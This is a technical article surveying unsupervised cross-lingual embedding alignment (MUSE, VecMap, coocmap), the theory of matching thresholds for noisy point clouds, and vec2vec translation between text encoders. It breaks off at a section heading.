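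A footnote in the paper reports that with other random seeds, roughly one run in ten for Estonian, Finnish and Greek did about as well as Turkish instead of scoring zero. An average over ten runs would therefore be around 3%, which matches neither the failed runs nor the successful one. The successful runs also show that the two spaces contained the information needed to find the map, although the program usually failed to find it.

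### Changing the settings but not the text

Søgaard and colleagues also made the search fail for English and Spanish without changing the training text. FastText can learn by predicting the surrounding words from the middle word (skip-gram) or the middle word from its surroundings (CBOW). Accuracy fell from 81.89% when both languages used skip-gram to 0.00% when Spanish used CBOW instead, and other settings for the Spanish vectors raised it to 0.13% at most. The Spanish CBOW vectors did about as well as the skip-gram vectors on a standard test of word similarity, so the vectors themselves were not bad.

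Smaller changes had little effect. For example, widening the Spanish context window from two words to ten lowered accuracy only to 81.28%. Because the paper gives no anchored score for the mixed case, we can't tell how much shared structure the change of algorithm removed. But a score of zero is clearly not enough to conclude that the training data were too different.

Reducing the number of dimensions from 300 to 40 lowered English–Spanish to 50%, but the three pairs that had failed reached 14% for Estonian, 15% for Finnish and 24% for Greek. Søgaard and colleagues suspect that the larger spaces capture rare peculiarities of each language. Smaller spaces would lose these peculiarities, which makes the shapes easier to match, but they also lose detail that a good dictionary needs.

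### Changing the subject area

Different languages are an extreme case of different training data. Changing the subject area is closer to what ordinarily happens when two teams train models on different collections. Søgaard and colleagues tested every combination of three domains (parliament, Wikipedia and medicine), with 1.1 million sentences per domain in each language.

Reducing Wikipedia to this size alone lowered English–Spanish accuracy without anchors from 81% to 47%, and mismatched domains then brought it close to zero. For Finnish and Hungarian, accuracy without anchors was poor in every combination, even when the domains matched. With identical words as anchors, many combinations still gave reasonable dictionaries, although the quality was uneven.

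Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?*, repeated the test with a stronger search method and got the same pattern. Without anchors, the method worked only for English–Spanish with matching domains, but it found a good solution for every combination when given 500 known word pairs or identical words. A change of domain therefore leaves a good deal of shared structure in place, even when a search without anchors fails to find it.

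### Measuring how different the shapes are

The embedding spaces are not strictly isomorphic, even for closely related languages. Søgaard and colleagues took ten samples of frequent English nouns and their Spanish translations, and linked each word to its nearest neighbour within its own language. The two networks had the same structure in only one of the ten samples, so the researchers needed a measure that allows for degrees of similarity.

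Their measure starts from the same networks of links, known as graphs. Let A be a table with a 1 wherever two words are linked, and D a diagonal table with each word's number of links. The matrix L = D − A is called the graph's Laplacian, and its eigenvalues λ summarise the graph's overall form without depending on which word is which. The difference between two graphs is

$$\Delta = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\lambda_i^{(1)} - \lambda_i^{(2)}\right)^2$$

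where the sum runs over the largest eigenvalues, enough of them to make up 90% of the total in at least one of the graphs. For example, three words that are all linked to each other have eigenvalues 3, 3 and 0. If the same words form a chain, with the two ends not linked, the eigenvalues are 3, 1 and 0. The difference Δ is then (3 − 3)² + (3 − 1)² = 4. Graphs of the same form always have Δ = 0, but a Δ of 0 doesn't guarantee the same form.

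Across the eight language pairs, Δ ranged from 2.07 for English–Spanish to 7.33 for English–Finnish. Accuracy without anchors fell as Δ rose, with a correlation strength of 0.89. Every pair with a Δ below 4 worked, and every pair above 5 failed. This pattern could reflect either a threshold between 4 and 5 or a steep slope, and eight points are too few to tell which. The correlation between Δ and the anchored scores was weaker, at about 0.69.

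The measure did less well in later tests. Patra, Moniz and colleagues (2019), in *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces*, found a correlation of only 0.61 with MUSE's accuracy on other language pairs, even after choosing the best number of words for it. They proposed the Gromov-Hausdorff distance instead:

$$d_{GH} = \min_{O}\ \max\left\{\max_x \min_y \lVert Ox-y\rVert,\ \max_y \min_x \lVert Ox-y\rVert\right\}$$

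For each rotation or reflection O, one finds the point that is furthest from its nearest neighbour in the other space. The distance is this worst case under the best possible O. Computing it exactly is intractable, so Patra and colleagues used a lower bound based on how clusters of words merge as the distance allowed between linked words increases. They applied it to the 5,000 most frequent words of each language:

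| Languages | Distance | No anchors | With a training dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–French | 0.17 | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| English–Spanish | 0.20 | 81.7% | 84.1% |
| Spanish–French | 0.24 | 85.5% | 87.1% |
| English–Ukrainian | 0.34 | 29.1% | 38.3% |
| English–Russian | 0.44 | 44.0% | 57.9% |
| English–Swedish | 0.46 | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| English–Greek | 0.47 | 37.9% | 47.6% |
| English–Hindi | 0.50 | 34.6% | 37.3% |
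| English–Korean | 0.92 | 5.1% | 37.5% |

The correlation between distance and accuracy was 0.87 without anchors and 0.74 with this training dictionary. Patra and colleagues conclude that the assumption of equal shape weakens as languages become less closely related. That is broadly right, but Swedish and Russian are at nearly the same measured distance from English, even though Swedish is a much closer relative. The measure probably also reflects the amount and content of each language's text.

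In the last two rows, accuracy with a dictionary is the same for Hindi and Korean, but accuracy without one falls from 35% to 5%, which points to a failure of the search rather than a loss of shared structure. In the Greek row, MUSE scored 38%, compared with 0.07% in the experiments of Søgaard and colleagues, who had trained their own embeddings. Different embeddings or a luckier seed could explain the gap, but the languages can't, because they were the same in both cases.

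Relational similarity is a simpler measure, but it needs known translations. One lists the cosines between all pairs of English words, lists the cosines between their translations in the same order, and correlates the two lists. *IsoVec* (Marchisio, Verma and colleagues, 2022) added this and other measures of shape to the training objective, so that a new language's space would resemble an existing English one. With known translation pairs to guide the training, the best variants raised accuracy from 15.2 to 16.9% for Bengali and from 14.4 to 17.1% for Ukrainian, but hardly at all for Tamil. So part of the mismatch between spaces comes from how the vectors are trained, and some of it can be removed without changing the text.

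### A better search method

In *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2018) showed that a better algorithm often succeeds on the same data where an earlier search failed. Their method, VecMap, replaces the adversarial start with a direct comparison of words. For each word, it lists the similarities to all other words of the same language and sorts them from highest to lowest. The sorted lists don't depend on which word each similarity belongs to, so they can be compared across languages. The English "two" and the Italian "due" have similar lists, whereas the Italian "cane" (dog) has a different one.

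This start is extremely weak. For English and Italian, it gave true translations an average cosine of 0.112, compared with 0.009 for a random map and 0.582 for the best map fitted with a dictionary. Only 0.52% of the translations were correct. Refinement then raised accuracy to 48%. To avoid getting stuck on a poor mapping, VecMap at first ignores a random 90% of the candidate matches in each round, and it considers more of them whenever progress stops.

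For English and Finnish, VecMap succeeded in all ten runs, with an average accuracy of 32.6%. MUSE failed in all ten runs on the same embeddings, with a best accuracy of 1.6%, so its failure on this pair reflected its own limits. The best system trained with 5,000 known word pairs scored 32.9%, so VecMap recovered nearly all of the structure that could be found with a dictionary.

When Artetxe and colleagues removed parts of the method, it again mostly either worked or failed completely. Accuracy dropped to about zero for all four language pairs when refinement began from a random dictionary or when they left out the correction for hubs. Ignoring some matches at random made no difference for the three easier pairs but was necessary for Finnish.

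VecMap can align some language pairs that MUSE cannot, but it still fails on many others. Vulić and colleagues tested it on 15 languages, most of them not closely related, in all 210 combinations of source and target. They scored each combination by mean reciprocal rank, which gives a word 1 if its correct translation comes first in the list of candidates, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on, then averages over the words. A combination counted as a failure only if all five runs scored close to zero. VecMap failed on 87 of the 210, including every combination with Korean or Thai as the source. MUSE does better on some pairs. In tests by Patra and colleagues, VecMap scored 0% on English and Chinese, while MUSE reached about 32%.

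### How many known pairs are enough

The paper by Vulić and colleagues also shows how the scores are distributed, which is more informative than the average. They counted the combinations that scored at most 0.01 and those that scored at most 0.05, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| Method | Up to 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.05 | Above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchors | 87 | 7 | 116 |
| 1,000 anchors, one Procrustes fit | 2 | 80 | 128 |
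| 1,000 anchors, with refinement | 0 | 0 | 210 |

With a single fit to 1,000 anchors, many combinations score poorly but few score zero, as expected if shared structure declines gradually. Without anchors, almost all combinations either fail completely or score well above zero. The anchored version with refinement, which also used some additional preprocessing, beat the version without anchors on all 210 combinations, even with only 500 known pairs.

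Distant languages still align less well even with anchors. Turkish and Thai scored only 0.11 with 500 anchors and 0.14 with 1,000, while Norwegian and Basque scored 0.27 and 0.30. All four scores come from combinations on which the search without anchors had failed.

Patra and colleagues varied the number of anchors more widely and found the same feedback. With 50 known pairs, plain refinement scored 0.3% from English to Spanish but 82.7% from Spanish to English. With 500 pairs, both directions scored above 81%. A method without this refinement improved much more steadily, from 0.1% with 50 pairs to 23% with 500 and 81% with 5,000. So the sharp change at around 50 pairs comes from the refinement, not from the two languages.

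A combined method, which fits known pairs and matches the overall clouds at the same time, gave 82% for English to Spanish with only 50 pairs. For English to Chinese it gave 33% with 50 pairs, 36% with 500 and 43% with 5,000. Once the search succeeds, adding known pairs brings modest gains, which are larger for the more distant language.

Some of the remaining errors are near misses. Patra and colleagues list English words that the method without anchors translated into related but incorrect Russian words, such as "aunt" as "grandmother", "Uruguay" as "Argentina" and "comedian" as "actor". A map with errors like these would be good enough to sort documents by topic, but not to translate them.

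### From dictionaries to translated sentences

Some systems learn to translate whole sentences without translated examples. They start from an alignment like the ones above, produce rough translations, and train on their own output in both directions. Marchisio, Duh and Koehn (2020), in *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?*, built such systems on VecMap and made the two training texts less alike in steps. At first, the French and English texts were translations of the same United Nations documents, though the sentences weren't paired up for the system. Then the two texts came from different United Nations documents. Finally, the French text came from the United Nations and the English text from web pages.

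The table shows the quality of translations into English as BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The last two columns show the dictionaries' average accuracy over about ten runs.

| Training texts | French, BLEU | Russian, BLEU | French dictionary | Russian dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same UN documents | 27.6 | 23.7 | 49.1% | 33.0% |
| Different UN documents | 27.0 | 21.2 | 38.5% | 25.8% |
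| UN documents and web pages | 3.9 | 0.7 | 8.0% | 0.0% |

After a small loss, the BLEU scores appear to collapse, but the size of the drop varies between runs. With United Nations documents and web pages, five of the ten French dictionaries had an accuracy below 0.1%, and the other five had between 15 and 17%. The BLEU score of 3.9 came from a run in which the dictionary failed. When Marchisio and colleagues ran the whole system again and the dictionary succeeded, the system scored 17.4.

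As the texts diverged, the accuracy of dictionaries from successful runs fell from 49% to 38% to about 16%, and the share of runs that failed rose from none to half. For Russian, every run failed in the last condition. An average over runs mixes these two effects, and a single run can show either a moderate loss or a total one. Marchisio and colleagues measured how far the English texts diverged by their shared vocabulary. The two sets of United Nations documents shared 54% of their common words, while the United Nations documents and web pages shared 26%. The study tested no conditions in between, so the level of overlap at which runs begin to fail is unknown.

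They also traced the randomness to the training of the embeddings. Running VecMap again on the same embeddings hardly changed the result, but retraining them on the same text could make the search succeed or fail. Small random differences in training decided whether two spaces were similar enough for the search to work, which suggests that these texts were close to the point where the method stops working.

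Kim, Graça and Ney (2020), in *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?*, found a more gradual decline with a different kind of system. They trained one transformer first on text in both languages and then to translate between them. The English text was always news. German to English scored 23.3 BLEU when the German text was also news, 18.4 when it came from general web pages and 11.5 when it came from the United Nations. Russian to English scored 11.9, 6.9 and 2.3 with the same three types of text.

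The slope may be gentler because a single network processed both languages with a shared vocabulary of word fragments, so names, numbers and similarly spelled words could serve as anchors. The size of the decline is also hard to interpret. The test sentences came from news articles, so some of the loss could come from training on a different kind of text rather than from the mismatch between the two languages.

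The date of the text also mattered. Chinese news from 2008 to 2018, paired with recent English news, gave 15.1 BLEU from English to Chinese with 1.7 million sentences, while Chinese news from 1995 to 2008 gave 1.9 even with 28.6 million sentences. The older articles also came from traditional news agencies rather than websites, so style may have mattered as much as date.

Kim and colleagues found the same dependence on the starting point as the work on dictionaries did. When they prepared the network on only 10,000 sentences, no amount of later training produced a usable translator. When they prepared it on 20 million, 100,000 more were enough to reach 20 BLEU. With an incomplete alignment, one system translated the German "vier" (four) as "eight", because either number fit the sentence and nothing in the training linked "vier" to a specific one.

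### How far better algorithms can go

The strongest evidence that the breaking point depends on the algorithm comes from *Accessing Higher Dimensions for Unsupervised Word Translation* (Wang, 2023). Its method, coocmap, counts how often each word appears within five words of every other and compares these long lists of counts directly, without using word embeddings. For difficult cases, it also caps extreme values. Once it has found a good solution, it removes the 20 strongest directions of variation, which can raise accuracy further.

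Wang did thousands of training runs with increasing amounts of text. Most runs ended with accuracy either near zero or above 50%, and for each pair of texts the method started to work at a fairly definite amount. The table shows this amount in megabytes per language, along with the amount needed to reach 50% accuracy. A megabyte holds somewhat less than 200,000 words.

| Languages | Kinds of text | Starts to work | Reaches 50% |
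|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | Both Wikipedia | 9 | 20 |
| English–Spanish | Wikipedia and news | 30 | 70 |
| English–Spanish | Wikipedia and parliament | 500 | 500 |
| English–Hungarian | Both parliament | 8 | 20 |
| English–Hungarian | Wikipedia and news | 140 | 600 |
| English–Hungarian | Wikipedia and parliament | Never | Never |

These results suggest that the earlier failures came from too little text. Wikipedia and parliamentary text in English and Spanish had seemed impossible to align without anchors, but coocmap reached about 70% with enough text. The amount it needs rises steeply as the domains move apart. With 100 megabytes of each, shared meaning appears to survive a change from Wikipedia to news but not from Wikipedia to parliament, although it appears to survive both when coocmap has a gigabyte of Wikipedia text and all the available Spanish proceedings.

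The sharp starting points occur as the amount of text increases while divergence stays fixed. They don't directly show what would happen if the amount of text stayed fixed and the domain changed gradually. An abrupt change seems likely there too, since the same search would go from succeeding to failing, but nobody in this line of work ran that experiment. Wang's accuracies cover only the 5,000 most common words of each language, so they aren't comparable with the percentages of Søgaard and colleagues.

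Wang also tested whether ordinary embeddings still contained the information. On English Wikipedia and Spanish news, VecMap failed with fastText vectors. When Wang computed the similarities between the same vectors, capped the extreme values and ran coocmap on the result, the search succeeded, though not in every run. The vectors still contained enough shared structure to match the two languages, but VecMap could not use it in that form.

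Even coocmap failed on English Wikipedia paired with Hungarian or Finnish parliamentary proceedings. The collection has only about 100 megabytes of Hungarian proceedings, and more text might have helped. Vulić and colleagues had already obtained good dictionaries across these domains and languages from 500 known word pairs, so even in the hardest cases the search failed before the shared meaning was lost.

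## Why matching without known pairs fails all at once

Programs that align word embeddings without a dictionary often find either most of the translations or almost none. Experiments alone can't show which failures a better program could avoid. Mathematicians have therefore studied a simplified version of the problem, where they can prove what any method could achieve. They proved several of the main results only in 2026.

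### A model of two clouds

Suppose model A gives each of n items a vector of d independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Model B gives each item a noisy copy of A's vector. Someone has shuffled B's list, so nobody knows which vector belongs to which item, and may also have rotated B's space. Niu, Schramm and Xu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Procrustes Matching via Tree Counts*, write this as

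$$Y_i = \rho\,Q X_{\pi(i)} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z_i$$

Here π is the hidden pairing, Q is the hidden rotation (reflections allowed) and Zᵢ is fresh noise. The correlation ρ runs from 0, when the clouds are unrelated, to 1, when B's cloud is an exact copy. After the right rotation aligns the clouds, the average cosine between counterparts is about ρ, so ρ stands for the structure the two models share.

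The pairing and the rotation are each easy to find once the other is known. The Procrustes formula gives the rotation from the pairing. If the rotation is known, the best pairing is the one with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds in a number of steps that grows as n³. Finding both at once is difficult, as Even, Ganassali and colleagues explain in *Aligning Embeddings and Geometric Random Graphs* (2024).

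### The threshold when the map is known

Wee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric planted matchings in high dimensions*, studied the easier case, in which one knows the rotation and has to find only the pairing. They treat B's vector as A's vector plus noise, with a variance in each coordinate of

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{d}{b\,\log n}, \qquad \text{which corresponds to } \rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

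The logarithm is natural, and a larger b means less noise. With 300 dimensions and 100,000 items, b = 2 corresponds to a noise variance of 13 and a correlation of about 0.27.

Earlier work had implied that if b is above 2, it is possible to correctly pair all but a share of the items that shrinks to zero as n grows. Wee and colleagues proved that if b is below 2, no method can correctly pair any fixed positive share of the items, however long it runs. The result holds when d grows faster than log n.

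Their proof shows why matching either mostly succeeds or mostly fails. It weights every possible pairing of the items by how well it fits the data. A correct pair multiplies a pairing's weight by about n^b, because the two vectors really are similar. Each item also has about n possible wrong partners, and chance similarities add a further factor of n^(b/2), so wrong pairs contribute about n^(1 + b/2) per item to the total weight. At b = 1.5 that is n^1.75 for wrong pairs against n^1.5 for correct ones. For 100,000 items, the combined weight of all pairings with a given number of correct pairs therefore falls by a factor of about 18 with each additional correct pair. This ratio is the same for every item, so almost all the weight is on pairings that are nearly all wrong. At b = 2 the two contributions are equal, and above that correct pairs contribute more.

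Counting information gives another explanation of the threshold. Picking one item out of n takes log n nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). According to *Shared information governs multi-view planted matching* (Wang and Hu, 2026), two counterparts share about (b/2) log n nats when correlations are weak, so b must reach 2 before a vector contains enough information to identify its partner.

Getting every pair right requires lower noise. In *Strong recovery of geometric planted matchings*, Kunisky and Niles-Weed (2021) proved that the best-fitting pairing has no errors when b is above 4. They also conjectured that below 4 it would be wrong for a positive share of items, but Wee and colleagues note that later work by Dai and colleagues contradicts this. When b is between 2 and 4, the pairing has errors, but their share shrinks to zero as n grows.

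The abrupt change also requires many dimensions. Kunisky and Niles-Weed found that when the number of dimensions d is much smaller than log n, where n is the number of items, the number of errors grows as a power of n, with an exponent that rises continuously from 0 to 1 as the noise increases. For 100,000 items log n is about 11.5, so a space of 300 dimensions is well outside this gradual case, provided all its dimensions matter about equally.

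### What a third model adds

Suppose a third model also has a noisy copy of the same cloud. Wee and colleagues proved that with K such copies, a simple method matches nearly everything once b exceeds K/(K − 1), which is 1.5 for three copies. So if b is between 1.5 and 2, no method can match any two of the models from their vectors alone, but adding the third makes it possible to match all three. A candidate triple has to be consistent in three comparisons instead of one, which rules out many accidental matches.

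Wee and colleagues asked whether a better method could go lower. Within months, Wang and Hu answered that the true threshold is 4/K. We can derive this number by counting information in the same way. K models form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair supplies (b/2) log n nats per item. Finding each of the K − 1 pairings requires log n nats per item. Setting the two totals equal gives b = 4/K, which is 4/3 for three models and 1 for four. Below this level, no method can match a positive share of items between any two of the models.

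In the example with 300 dimensions, a third model would lower the required correlation from about 0.27 to 0.22. The improvement is modest, but two models can share enough structure to be matched with the help of a third even when every comparison between the two fails. In that case, matching A to C and C to B separately and then combining the results doesn't work, because neither match is possible alone.

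### When the rotation is hidden too

Without knowing the rotation, we can't compare coordinates across the clouds, but the rotation doesn't change the relations between points within each cloud. Niu and colleagues use these relations to give every point a signature. They sum products of coordinates over a great many small tree-shaped patterns that connect the point to others, then match points with similar signatures.

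A pattern with K links gives only a faint signal, because the squared signal shrinks as ρ^(4K). However, the number of different patterns grows roughly as (1/0.338)^K, where 0.338 is a constant from the mathematics of counting trees. Combining all the patterns gives a ratio of signal to noise of roughly

$$\left(\frac{\rho^4}{0.338}\right)^K$$

With K = 100, this is about 670 at a correlation of 0.775 and 0.0005 at 0.748. The method needs K to grow with log n, so the change gets sharper as the number of items increases. In the limit, the method recovers every pair if ρ is above about 0.76 and d exceeds some power of log n. Earlier guarantees for fast methods in many dimensions required nearly perfect correlation.

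Much less correlation is enough in principle. Niu and colleagues prove that a search through all possible pairings finds the right one if ρ² is at least a fixed multiple of the larger of (log n)/d and √((log n)/n). With 300 dimensions and 100,000 items, these terms are 0.038 and 0.011. The larger one has the same form as the threshold for a known map, so not knowing the rotation raises the required ρ² by at most a constant factor, as long as d is well below √(n log n). But no computer could search through all the pairings of 100,000 items. At a correlation of 0.5, one could use the map to match nearly every item in the example to its counterpart, but the tree method has no guarantee of finding that map.

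Researchers only partly know how much of this gap faster algorithms can close. In *Graph Matching in Random Geometric Graphs I*, Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) give an algorithm that works at any fixed positive correlation in a closely related problem. There, the points are unit vectors, and the algorithm uses only whether the similarity of each pair of points in the same cloud exceeds a cut-off. Its running time is polynomial, growing as a fixed power of n. Huang and colleagues suggest that such algorithms have no sharp correlation threshold and instead need more computation as the correlation falls.

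However, the algorithm needs K pairs of counterparts to start, and because none are known, it tries every possible choice. For moderately many dimensions, the proof requires K to be greater than 400/ρ⁸, so the guaranteed running time is n to a power above 400 even if the correlation is perfect. Given the K true pairs, the rest takes only about n³ steps. In the dictionary experiments, a modest number of known pairs also made failing searches succeed, though the difference was less extreme.

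There is evidence that no fast algorithm can succeed if the correlation shrinks towards zero as n grows. Huang and colleagues show that low-degree polynomials in the data can't even distinguish matched clouds from unrelated ones once ρ² is much smaller than 1/log n. According to *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures* (2026), such polynomials perform as well as the best known fast algorithms on many problems, so researchers regard their failure as strong evidence of difficulty. It isn't proof, and *Low-degree hardness rules out eigenvalue tests but not eigenvector tests* (2026) notes that counterexamples have refuted the general conjecture behind this reasoning.

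### When part of the pairing survives

Matching problems aren't always all-or-nothing. Wu, Xu and Yu (2022), in *Settling the Sharp Reconstruction Thresholds of Random Graph Matching*, studied items connected by links instead of represented by vectors. Two networks each keep a random subset of the links in a common parent network, and the task is to find which item in one corresponds to which in the other.

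Wu and colleagues studied networks in which every pair of items has a normally distributed weight instead of a link, and found an even sharper change than for point clouds. Below the threshold, no method can correctly match more than a negligible share of items, and above it the best-fitting pairing matches every item correctly. Dense networks of links also have a threshold, below which almost no items can be matched and above which almost all can, but matching every item requires more agreement between the networks.

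In sparse networks, a method can match a positive share of items when the average item has only a handful of links in common between the two networks, but matching nearly all of them requires that average to grow without limit. If the average is three, about 5% of items have no common links, and no method can place them except by luck, while better-connected items may still be identifiable. Items in the Gaussian clouds become unmatchable together because they all have about the same amount of evidence, whereas in a sparse network the evidence varies from item to item.

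Embedding spaces look more like the dense case, since every word has some similarity to every other word. But if two models agreed only about each word's few nearest neighbours, the sparse case might apply better, and part of the pairing could still be recovered.

### Fitting a map with anchors

Anchors remove the all-or-nothing behaviour from the search for the map. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, gives the error of a Procrustes fit with m anchors in k dimensions and noise of variance σ². If m is at least several times k, the error is of order

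$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}}$$

Doubling the noise doubles the error in the fitted map, and using four times as many anchors halves it. In the two-cloud model, lowering the correlation from 0.7 to 0.5 raises σ² from about 1 to 3, so fitting the map equally well takes roughly three times as many anchors. The fit does not suddenly break down at any correlation above zero.

The number of anchors has a sharp threshold. Without noise, 300 independent anchors determine a rotation in 300 dimensions exactly, and 299 leave two possible solutions, which are mirror images of each other. With 200, 4,950 angles remain undetermined. An experiment avoids this threshold if it keeps a fixed, ample set of anchors while increasing data divergence.

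### Accuracy when the map is known

Even with a perfect map, top-1 accuracy doesn't fall in proportion to the correlation. Take one of B's vectors, map it into A's space, scale it to length 1 and compute its inner product with each of A's vectors. The scores of the wrong candidates behave like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. With 100,000 candidates, the highest of them averages about 4.4. The right candidate's score is about ρ√d, plus normal noise with variance 1 − ρ². So

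$$\text{top-1} \approx P\left(\rho\sqrt{d} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,g > \max_{j<n} g_j\right)$$

where g and all the gⱼ are independent standard normal numbers. At ρ = 0.25 and d = 300, the right candidate scores 4.33 on average, just below the best wrong one, so it wins a little less than half the time. The same calculation for other values gives:

| Correlation ρ | Top-1 accuracy, 300 dimensions | Top-1 accuracy, 3,000 dimensions |
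|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | below 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 0.05 | below 0.1% | 6% |
| 0.08 | 0.2% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 0.5% | 86% |
| 0.13 | 2% | 99.6% |
| 0.20 | 18% | above 99.9% |
| 0.25 | 48% | above 99.9% |
| 0.30 | 79% | above 99.9% |
| 0.35 | 96% | above 99.9% |
| 0.40 | 99.6% | above 99.9% |

These figures ignore small differences in the lengths of the vectors, which could shift them by a few percentage points.

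In 300 dimensions, accuracy rises from under 1% to over 99% as the correlation increases from 0.1 to 0.4. In 3,000 dimensions, the same rise happens between about 0.03 and 0.13, a range about a third as wide. But the centre of the range is also closer to zero, at about 0.08 instead of 0.25. The correlation has to increase roughly fourfold in both cases, so the rise is no sharper relative to the correlation at which it occurs.

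The transition gets sharper with more items, but very slowly. With 100,000 items, raising accuracy from 10% to 90% requires the correlation to rise by a factor of almost 1.9. With ten billion, the factor would still be about 1.5. The threshold at b = 2 applies in the limit of many items, and real vocabularies are far too small to come close to that limit. A correlation of 0.25 in 300 dimensions corresponds to b = 1.74, where the theorem implies total failure for large enough n, yet 48% of items are still matched correctly. Even with 10²⁰ items and the same b, about a third would be matched correctly if d were large enough.

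If the map between the two models is known, matching accuracy should therefore fall steeply in practice as their training data diverge, but still pass through intermediate levels. When a search without known pairs suddenly goes from producing a useful dictionary to finding no correct matches, the more likely cause is that the map is unknown, because every word's match depends on it.

### Steps that come from the measure

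The table also shows how the choice of score can make a gradual change look abrupt. In this model, the average cosine between counterparts is ρ. If new training data lowered ρ steadily from 0.4 to 0.1, a plot of the average cosine would be a straight line, but top-1 accuracy would stay near 100% for a while, fall steeply and then level off near zero.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in 2023 about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their case. The probability of a correct answer may rise smoothly with model size, but a score that counts only fully correct answers can make the rise look like a jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the results with continuous scores, most of the curves became smooth.

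A continuous score is a useful check, but it doesn't always remove a jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that, on two collections of exam questions, accuracy and two continuous scores all started improving once the model's training loss fell below a certain level. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, small models that had learned addition from different seeds still fell into separate clusters under a continuous score, the largest loss on any token of the correct answer.

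The threshold that Wee and colleagues found passes this check. They also measured error by distance, so a near miss counts as only a small error. Below b = 2, in the limit, even the best possible estimate of where an item's counterpart lies is no better than always guessing the centre of the cloud.

In few dimensions, the two ways of scoring can disagree completely. Even and colleagues show that when d is much smaller than log n, it may be impossible to identify the right partners but still possible to pair every point with one close to its true partner. With 100,000 points in a plane, finding exact partners requires noise well below 0.003, while finding close ones only requires noise well below 0.7. In many dimensions, random points are all far apart, so a wrong partner is rarely close to the true one and the two scores agree.

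In real dictionaries, the wrong translations may therefore help tell the causes apart. If accuracy is low but the wrong translations are close in meaning to the right ones, the strictness of top-1 accuracy probably explains much of the drop. If they are unrelated to the right ones, the search has probably failed to find the map.

### How real embeddings differ

Assuming independent normal coordinates makes the proofs possible, but it also makes the rotation unusually hard to find. A cloud of such points looks about the same from every direction, so a program can use only random irregularities to find the rotation. Real embedding spaces spread further in some directions than in others and contain clusters of related words. This structure may be why VecMap could align English and Italian, even though the best map fitted with a dictionary gave translations an average cosine of only 0.582. The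 tree method's guarantee starts at ρ = 0.76, but the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, since average cosine equals ρ only in the idealised model.

A distinctive shape helps only if it has no misleading symmetries. For example, if a cloud looked the same after a reflection, no program could use its shape to determine which of two maps was right. Li notes that Syrota and colleagues have worked out when the data's symmetries allow alignment without known pairs.

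Uneven directions also reduce the number of dimensions that help identify a word. If vectors with 300 coordinates behaved like vectors with 50 independent ones, accuracy with a known map would reach 50% at a correlation of about 0.6 instead of 0.25. Two pairs of models with the same average cosine could then have very different dictionary accuracy.

The model also assumes that the noise affects each item independently. A change in training text more plausibly moves related words together, such as all the names of diseases. Real words also have close neighbours, which leads to errors like the Russian dictionary's translation of "Uruguay" as "Argentina". Such errors hardly occur among random points in 300 dimensions.

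Some of the assumptions matter less. Wang and Hu prove that when the distributions are known, the thresholds for matching nearly all items hold for many kinds of independent coordinates, and also when each model is missing some items at random. When the map is known, *Geometric planted matchings beyond the Gaussian model* (2024) finds that reasonable methods can rely on the positions of the points alone and don't require the exact form of the noise.

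Real concepts don't all have the same correlation, which is probably the main reason a loss would be gradual. Suppose half the words have a correlation of 0.35 and the other half 0.15. In 300 dimensions, the first group would score 96% and the second 4%, for an average of 50%. A vocabulary in which every word had a correlation of 0.25 would score almost the same. As the training data diverge further, the mixed vocabulary would lose its words in stages, over a wider range of divergence than the uniform one.

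## Translating between text encoders and between specialised scientific models

Search tools now often rely on text encoders, which turn a whole sentence or passage into one vector. Matching the vectors of two encoders without known pairs is harder in one respect than matching the words of two languages. A language has a limited vocabulary, and most of its common words have a counterpart in the other language. The number of possible passages is unlimited, so the two collections of vectors may come from entirely different texts and contain no true pairs.

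Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, showed that a program can learn to translate between encoders. Their method, vec2vec, takes vectors from an unknown encoder and estimates the vectors a known encoder would have produced for the same texts. This is a security risk because someone who steals a database of vectors could use vec2vec to learn about the documents behind them.

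### How vec2vec works

Each encoder has an input adapter A and an output adapter B, which are small neural networks. A further network T sits between them and serves both encoders. To translate from encoder 1 to encoder 2, and back again, vec2vec computes

$$F_{1\to2} = B_2\circ T\circ A_1, \qquad F_{2\to1} = B_1\circ T\circ A_2$$

The network A₁ maps a vector from encoder 1 into a latent space, a set of coordinates common to both encoders. A second network, T, processes the vector in that space, and a third, B₂, converts the result into a vector for encoder 2. Because the networks are nonlinear, the overall map from encoder 1 to encoder 2 doesn't have to be a rotation.

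Vec2vec trains without correct translations to learn from, so it combines several indirect tests. Like MUSE, it uses adversarial training, with one pair of classifiers for the translated vectors and another for the shared latent space. These adversarial losses compare only the overall distributions of vectors, so the classifiers might not detect a translator that sent every text about cats to the region for dogs and vice versa.

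Two further losses check that the translator keeps the information in each vector. Reconstruction requires a vector that enters the latent space and returns to its own encoder's space to come back nearly unchanged. Cycle consistency requires the same of a vector that goes to the other encoder and back:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cycle}} = \mathbb{E}_x\lVert F_{2\to1}(F_{1\to2}(x)) - x\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_y\lVert F_{1\to2}(F_{2\to1}(y)) - y\rVert^2$$

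A translator that swaps cats and dogs in both directions also passes this test. The last loss therefore penalises differences between the pairwise similarities among translated vectors and those among real ones. If texts about lions lie closer to texts about cats than to texts about dogs, the swap changes those similarities and the loss rises.

### Results on familiar text

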